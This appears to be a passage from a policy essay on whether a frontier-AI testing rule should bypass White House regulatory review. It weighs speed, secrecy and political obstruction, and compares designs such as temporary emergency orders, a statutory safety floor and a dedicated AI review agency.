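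## Whether weak cost-benefit methods justify leaving the review process

Even if critics are right that cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophic AI risk badly, skipping White House review would not give the Commerce Department a better way to decide on its hypothetical testing rule. Officials who issued the rule as a security measure would still have to choose between a compute threshold and a capability threshold, and they would know no more about the chance of a catastrophe.

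### Changing the method without changing the procedure

Agencies already send OIRA some rules that they are not allowed to base on cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set national air-quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and it cannot relax them to save money. It still writes an impact analysis for them. According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency used its analysis of the 2024 limit on fine particles to tell the public that the limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths.

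Congress could do something similar for AI. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach". A law could therefore direct the Commerce Department to guard against the worst plausible outcome, and OIRA would have to review the testing rule on those terms. Without such a law, the department could not follow maximin strictly, because it would still have to conclude that the rule's benefits justified its costs. But it could describe the worst case in detail and explain why that case deserved the most weight.

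Officials outside the review system can use cost-benefit methods too. Pentagon analysts compared weapons by cost and performance for decades without OIRA's involvement. A security agency could publish a break-even figure for an AI order, or have economists with clearances calculate one in secret.

Distrust of cost-benefit analysis is a reason to ask for different analysis, but leaving the review process requires a separate justification. Supporters of a bypass can argue that ordinary review is slow, that it exposes secrets, or that a White House hostile to regulation can use it to block good rules.

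### Speed

Developers release frontier models faster than agencies write rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Suppose the department had sent OIRA a draft testing rule on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out. If OIRA had used all the time allowed for its two reviews and the comment period had lasted 60 days, the final rule could not have appeared before February 4, 2027, even if the department had needed no time to answer the comments. At the hypothetical rate of 12 dangerous models a year, developers would have released about eight by that date.

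OIRA can finish reviews before its deadlines. The 1993 order also shortens the second review to 45 days if the facts behind the rule have not materially changed, although the facts about AI often will have changed.

A recent nuclear rule gives a more realistic idea of how long a rule can take. In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting reactor developers reuse test data from government demonstration projects. It received 136 comment submissions and finished the rule 203 days after proposing it, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The White House wanted this rule. The NRC traces it to an executive order of May 2025, so the whole process took 17 months.

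The cost of such a delay depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The earlier break-even example assumed a catastrophe costing $13 trillion. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and the testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk, the rule would avert $1.3 billion a year in expected losses. Delaying it by 240 days would therefore add about $850 million in expected losses. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the same delay would add about $85 million.

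The department might gain by waiting. In the invented example, better analysis could save $90 million a year. Leaving aside the testing costs that developers avoid during the delay, that saving would take more than nine years to make up for the delay at the higher risk, but less than a year at the lower risk.

When the danger looks high, the department has good reason to act before it finishes its analysis, but much less reason to abandon the analysis, because two existing procedures let it put a rule into force and improve it later.

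The emergency provision of Executive Order 12866 requires an agency to complete only as much of the analysis as is practicable. It applies in "emergency situations", which the order does not define, and when an agency must by law act faster than normal review allows. Congress could therefore trigger the provision by putting a short deadline in an AI statute. Its main weakness is that the agency has no duty to finish the analysis later.

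An agency can also issue an interim final rule, as BIS did for chips in November 2026, and revise it after taking comments. A department without BIS's statutory exemption can do this if it has good cause, meaning that prior notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. OIRA can still review the rule before it takes effect. The Commerce Department could combine this route with the emergency provision and have a testing rule in force within weeks. However, the companies covered would have to comply with a threshold that nobody outside government had checked.

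Claiming the foreign-affairs exemption instead might not save any time. Donohue (2026) found in *The National Security Administrative State* that courts have narrowed this exemption from public comment. Judges ask whether a rule clearly and directly involves foreign affairs, or whether inviting comments would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". In 2020 a judge refused the exemption for State and Commerce Department rules on 3D-printed guns. In 2022 a federal trade court refused it even for tariffs on Chinese goods, because the government had not explained what harm comments would do.

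The government has tried to widen the exemption. In March 2025 the State Department declared that every federal effort to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border is a foreign-affairs function. Donohue doubts that courts will accept this, since their rulings have been narrowing the exemption.

Export rules have their own statutory exemption, but the testing rule could be challenged in court. A judge might leave it in force while the department took comments, as happened with airport body scanners, or strike it down and make the department start again.

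### Secrecy

Some of the evidence behind an AI rule would be dangerous to publish. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and intelligence about who is trying to steal models could expose its source. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument. Donohue describes a 2008 ruling on a post-September 11 programme that required some foreign men to register with the government and be fingerprinted. The court agreed that public comment might reveal intelligence about why the government feared people from particular countries, damage relations with those countries and slow defences against an attack.

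These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but not from OIRA, whose staff are government employees and can hold security clearances. Executive Order 12866 already lists the president's national security adviser among the president's advisers on regulatory policy.

The department could put its secret evidence in a classified annex and publish the rest. For the testing rule, the annex might hold the test questions, the intelligence on thieves and the details of any bypass. The public analysis would still include the cost of each threshold, the miss rate of the screening test and the break-even figure. Cleared biologists could read the annex and state publicly, without giving their reasons, whether they thought the danger from each model was above or below the break-even figure.

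The government has used each part of this arrangement before:

- In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission generally favoured public comment on rules about access to secret nuclear data. It sometimes sent rules about protecting the data to selected groups of experts instead.
- When an organisation challenges its listing as a foreign terrorist group, judges can consider classified information that the government submits to the court.
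- After losing a lawsuit over the No Fly List in 2014, the government agreed to give affected Americans the criteria for their listing and, where security allowed, a summary of the information behind it. An appeals court later found the new procedures sufficient.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to the classified benchmark that the government now uses for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The proposal would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, assess the standard. These centres already have staff working in secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict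 outside work. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government would also publish its criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and money. A bigger limitation is that these centres depend on government contracts. They would be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark, but less comfortable saying that the government had exaggerated a threat. Published summaries have a similar weakness, since the officials who write them choose what to leave out. Even so, both the centres and the summaries would give outsiders more to check than a secret order does.

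### A White House that opposes regulation

Some supporters of a bypass may fear OIRA itself. A president who dislikes regulation can have OIRA keep asking for a benefit estimate that nobody can produce, and a rule against a catastrophe that has never happened is easy to obstruct this way.

The 2025 ten-for-one order makes this fear reasonable. Under the order, the OMB director sets a yearly cost allowance for each agency, which the agency may exceed only if the law requires the rule or the director approves in writing. The order also covers statements of "particular applicability", so unlike Executive Order 12866, it applies to instructions to a single company.

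The order exempts national-security rules from its limit on costs, but not from OIRA review. Officials may be tempted to relabel the testing rule as a national-security rule, but the department could claim the exemption and still submit a full impact analysis. *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), a White House order issued weeks later on finding regulations to cut, has a similar exemption.

The exemption is also less useful than it looks, because the White House controls who gets it. The OMB director issues the guidance on what counts as a regulation under the order and can exempt any other rule, and must do so when the president's chief of staff asks. The White House can therefore lift the limit for the testing rule without mentioning security if it wants the rule, and the director can dispute the security label if it doesn't.

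In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in a rule that also weakened pollution limits for gas turbines at power plants, as WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reported. The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would keep estimating the tons of pollution a rule prevented while it looked for better techniques, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026).

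The EPA kept its dollar estimates of what companies would pay. Resources for the Future points out that those estimates are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty. The organization adds that the EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for health benefits for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved the agency's methods. EPA head Lee Zeldin replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* notes that the turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits.

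The EPA's reasoning is uncomfortably close to premise 2 of the bypass argument. People who say catastrophic AI risk is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis hope officials will respond with more caution. The EPA said health benefits were too uncertain to value and left them out of a rule that loosened limits. If an agency can leave out the benefits of limiting pollutants that scientists have studied for decades, it could certainly leave out the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe.

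Courts offer limited protection against weak cost-benefit methods. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies have to consider both costs and benefits but that there is no enforceable requirement for how they do it.

None of this does much to support a security route, because the president controls that route too. The Commerce Secretary and the national security adviser answer to the president, who also appoints the head of OIRA. A White House that would block the testing rule in review is unlikely to issue it as a security order. It might instead use its security powers against one disfavoured company, since an order can name a single developer while a general rule covers everyone who meets its terms. The June 2026 order, for instance, applied to a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

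An agency can withdraw an unreviewed order without a new round of comments, so advocates who won a strict AI order from one president could lose it on the next president's first day.

Publishing a cost-benefit analysis has some value even when an administration distorts it. Resources for the Future could answer the EPA point by point because the agency had published its reasons. If the agency had acted by secret order, economists would have had no published reasoning to rebut.

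A bypass would help if White House security officials supported the testing rule and OIRA opposed it. But the head of the Commerce Department, or of another agency with a significant interest, such as Defense, can already appeal to the president or vice president, whose advisers have 60 days to make recommendations. Security officials who bypassed OIRA would avoid that appeal and perhaps secure a rule that the president would have rejected.

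### Designs that keep part of each approach

Five designs would let the government act faster, or give more weight to the worst case, while keeping some of what review provides.

| Design | Compares alternatives | Puts numbers on trade-offs | Shows its reasoning | Corrects mistakes | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary order with analysis due afterwards | Late | Late | Late, in summary | Yes, when the order expires | None before acting |
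| Safety floor set by statute | Yes, among ways to reach the floor | Fully only above the floor | Yes | As in ordinary review | A new law, then ordinary rulemaking |
| Cheapest route to a fixed risk target | Yes | Costs only | Yes | Yes, if someone measures results | Ordinary rulemaking, with less argument over benefits |
| Statutory AI review agency | Yes, among remedies | Only if the law requires it | Partly | Yes, if the law allows appeals | A new law and a start-up period, then days or weeks per case |
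| White House catastrophic-risk review | Yes, across many dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if repeated | Months, but it holds up no rule |

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for the temporary order. When the NRC has to act at once to keep a reactor safe, "the documented evaluation may follow rather than precede the regulatory action", according to eCFR's *Backfitting*, the current text of the rule on changes to licensed plants. The evaluation must explain the order's purpose, the reasons for it and why the commission skipped the usual analysis. An AI version of the rule should set a deadline for the evaluation, which the nuclear rule doesn't do.

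For example, an order might expire after seven days unless the department gave reviewers with security clearances a comparison with milder measures. If the June shutdown cost $50 million a day (an invented figure), the public would lose at most $350 million before the department had to justify continuing, compared with $900 million over 18 days. Officials might still renew such orders out of habit, so the law would need to limit renewals or require approval from a judge or a senior official outside the department. The design works best for models that a developer hosts itself.

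The nuclear safety floor deals more directly with the complaint about method. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The D.C. Circuit described a "two-tier structure" in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The commission must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. It may then require extra safety beyond that level, and can weigh the costs and benefits of those additional requirements as strictly as it chooses.

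That case shows how easily cost can re-enter safety decisions. The court threw out a 1985 rule because it could have let the commission consider cost when reinterpreting what counted as adequate protection. The commission rewrote the rule, and the same court upheld the new version (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1989). Today the commission can order a change beyond adequate protection only if it would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. If there are several ways to achieve adequate protection, the plant's owner can normally choose the cheapest.

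Congress could set a similar floor for AI, for example by forbidding the release of a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. If the compute threshold and the capability threshold both enforced that floor, the department could choose between them based on cost. It would then use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to add a second round of tests. It would not need to know the probability of a catastrophe to defend the floor.

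Someone would still have to decide how much protection is adequate, which the D.C. Circuit distinguished from absolute protection. Officials barred from discussing cost can still consider it, and then the public never sees the trade-off. The NRC also has decades of experience calculating how reactors fail, but no one can make the same calculations for a frontier model.

A safety floor set without regard to cost doesn't require exemption from White House review either. The NRC's October 2026 rule has sections on both Executive Order 12866 and the ten-for-one order, because President Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies in 2025. Nuclear law also doesn't keep politics out of safety regulation. In July 2026 the commission proposed dropping its 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). That principle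 is separate from the adequate-protection floor, but the proposal shows how far a regulator can revise safety rules when a president wants more reactors.

With a fixed risk target, Congress or the president sets the level of safety and analysts find the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose the target in the invented example is to fully test eight of the 12 dangerous models, and screening misses a third of them. The capability threshold would then just meet the target, for $90 million a year. Raising the target to ten would require the $200 million compute threshold, so the last two models would cost $55 million each. Legislators could decide whether that was worth paying without first agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, though the analysis wouldn't show whether eight or ten was the right target. Circular A-4 already calls for this kind of cost-effectiveness analysis of major health and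 safety rules, so the department could do it without an exemption.

Rasser's statutory review agency would have its own emergency powers, enough money and staff to test companies' claims, safeguards against industry capture, and eventually agreements with allies to recognise one another's reviews. It would apply the same process to every developer. Such an agency would probably do the most to make emergency decisions fair, because it could choose from several remedies and would not have to stretch export law. But an agency that deals only with AI security may give too little weight to what its orders cost everyone else. Congress could require it to publish a short cost estimate with each decision and to submit its general rules to OIRA as usual.

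Each of these designs assumes that somebody in government wants to act. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) argues that often nobody does, and that this is the main obstacle to managing catastrophic risk. OIRA reviews what agencies propose, so it never considers whether doing nothing was a mistake. Better cost-benefit methods would not change that, because agencies would apply them only to rules they had already decided to write. Dangers such as advanced AI also tend not to be any single department's responsibility, and most of the people they threaten can't vote in US elections because they live abroad or have not been born.

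Livermore agrees with supporters of a bypass that procedure matters more than method, but wants more review. He proposes that the president order OIRA to lead a government-wide search for catastrophic risks and for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The public would have at least one chance to comment, and the results could include new rules, requests for legislation or money for research.

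OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public letters urging them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, it had agencies search their existing rules for improvements, and they found several hundred, with promised savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that neither effort had overwhelming results, and warns that OIRA is already so stretched that it would need more staff for the review. The review would also produce only recommendations, so it could not stop the release of a dangerous model due out next week.

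A single statute could combine several of the designs by setting a safety floor, giving the Commerce Department six months to write the testing rule, and allowing seven-day emergency orders in the meantime. The six-month deadline would let the department use the faster form of OIRA review. Only Congress can do all of that, but a president could by executive order start a catastrophic-risk review or put an expiry date on every emergency AI order.
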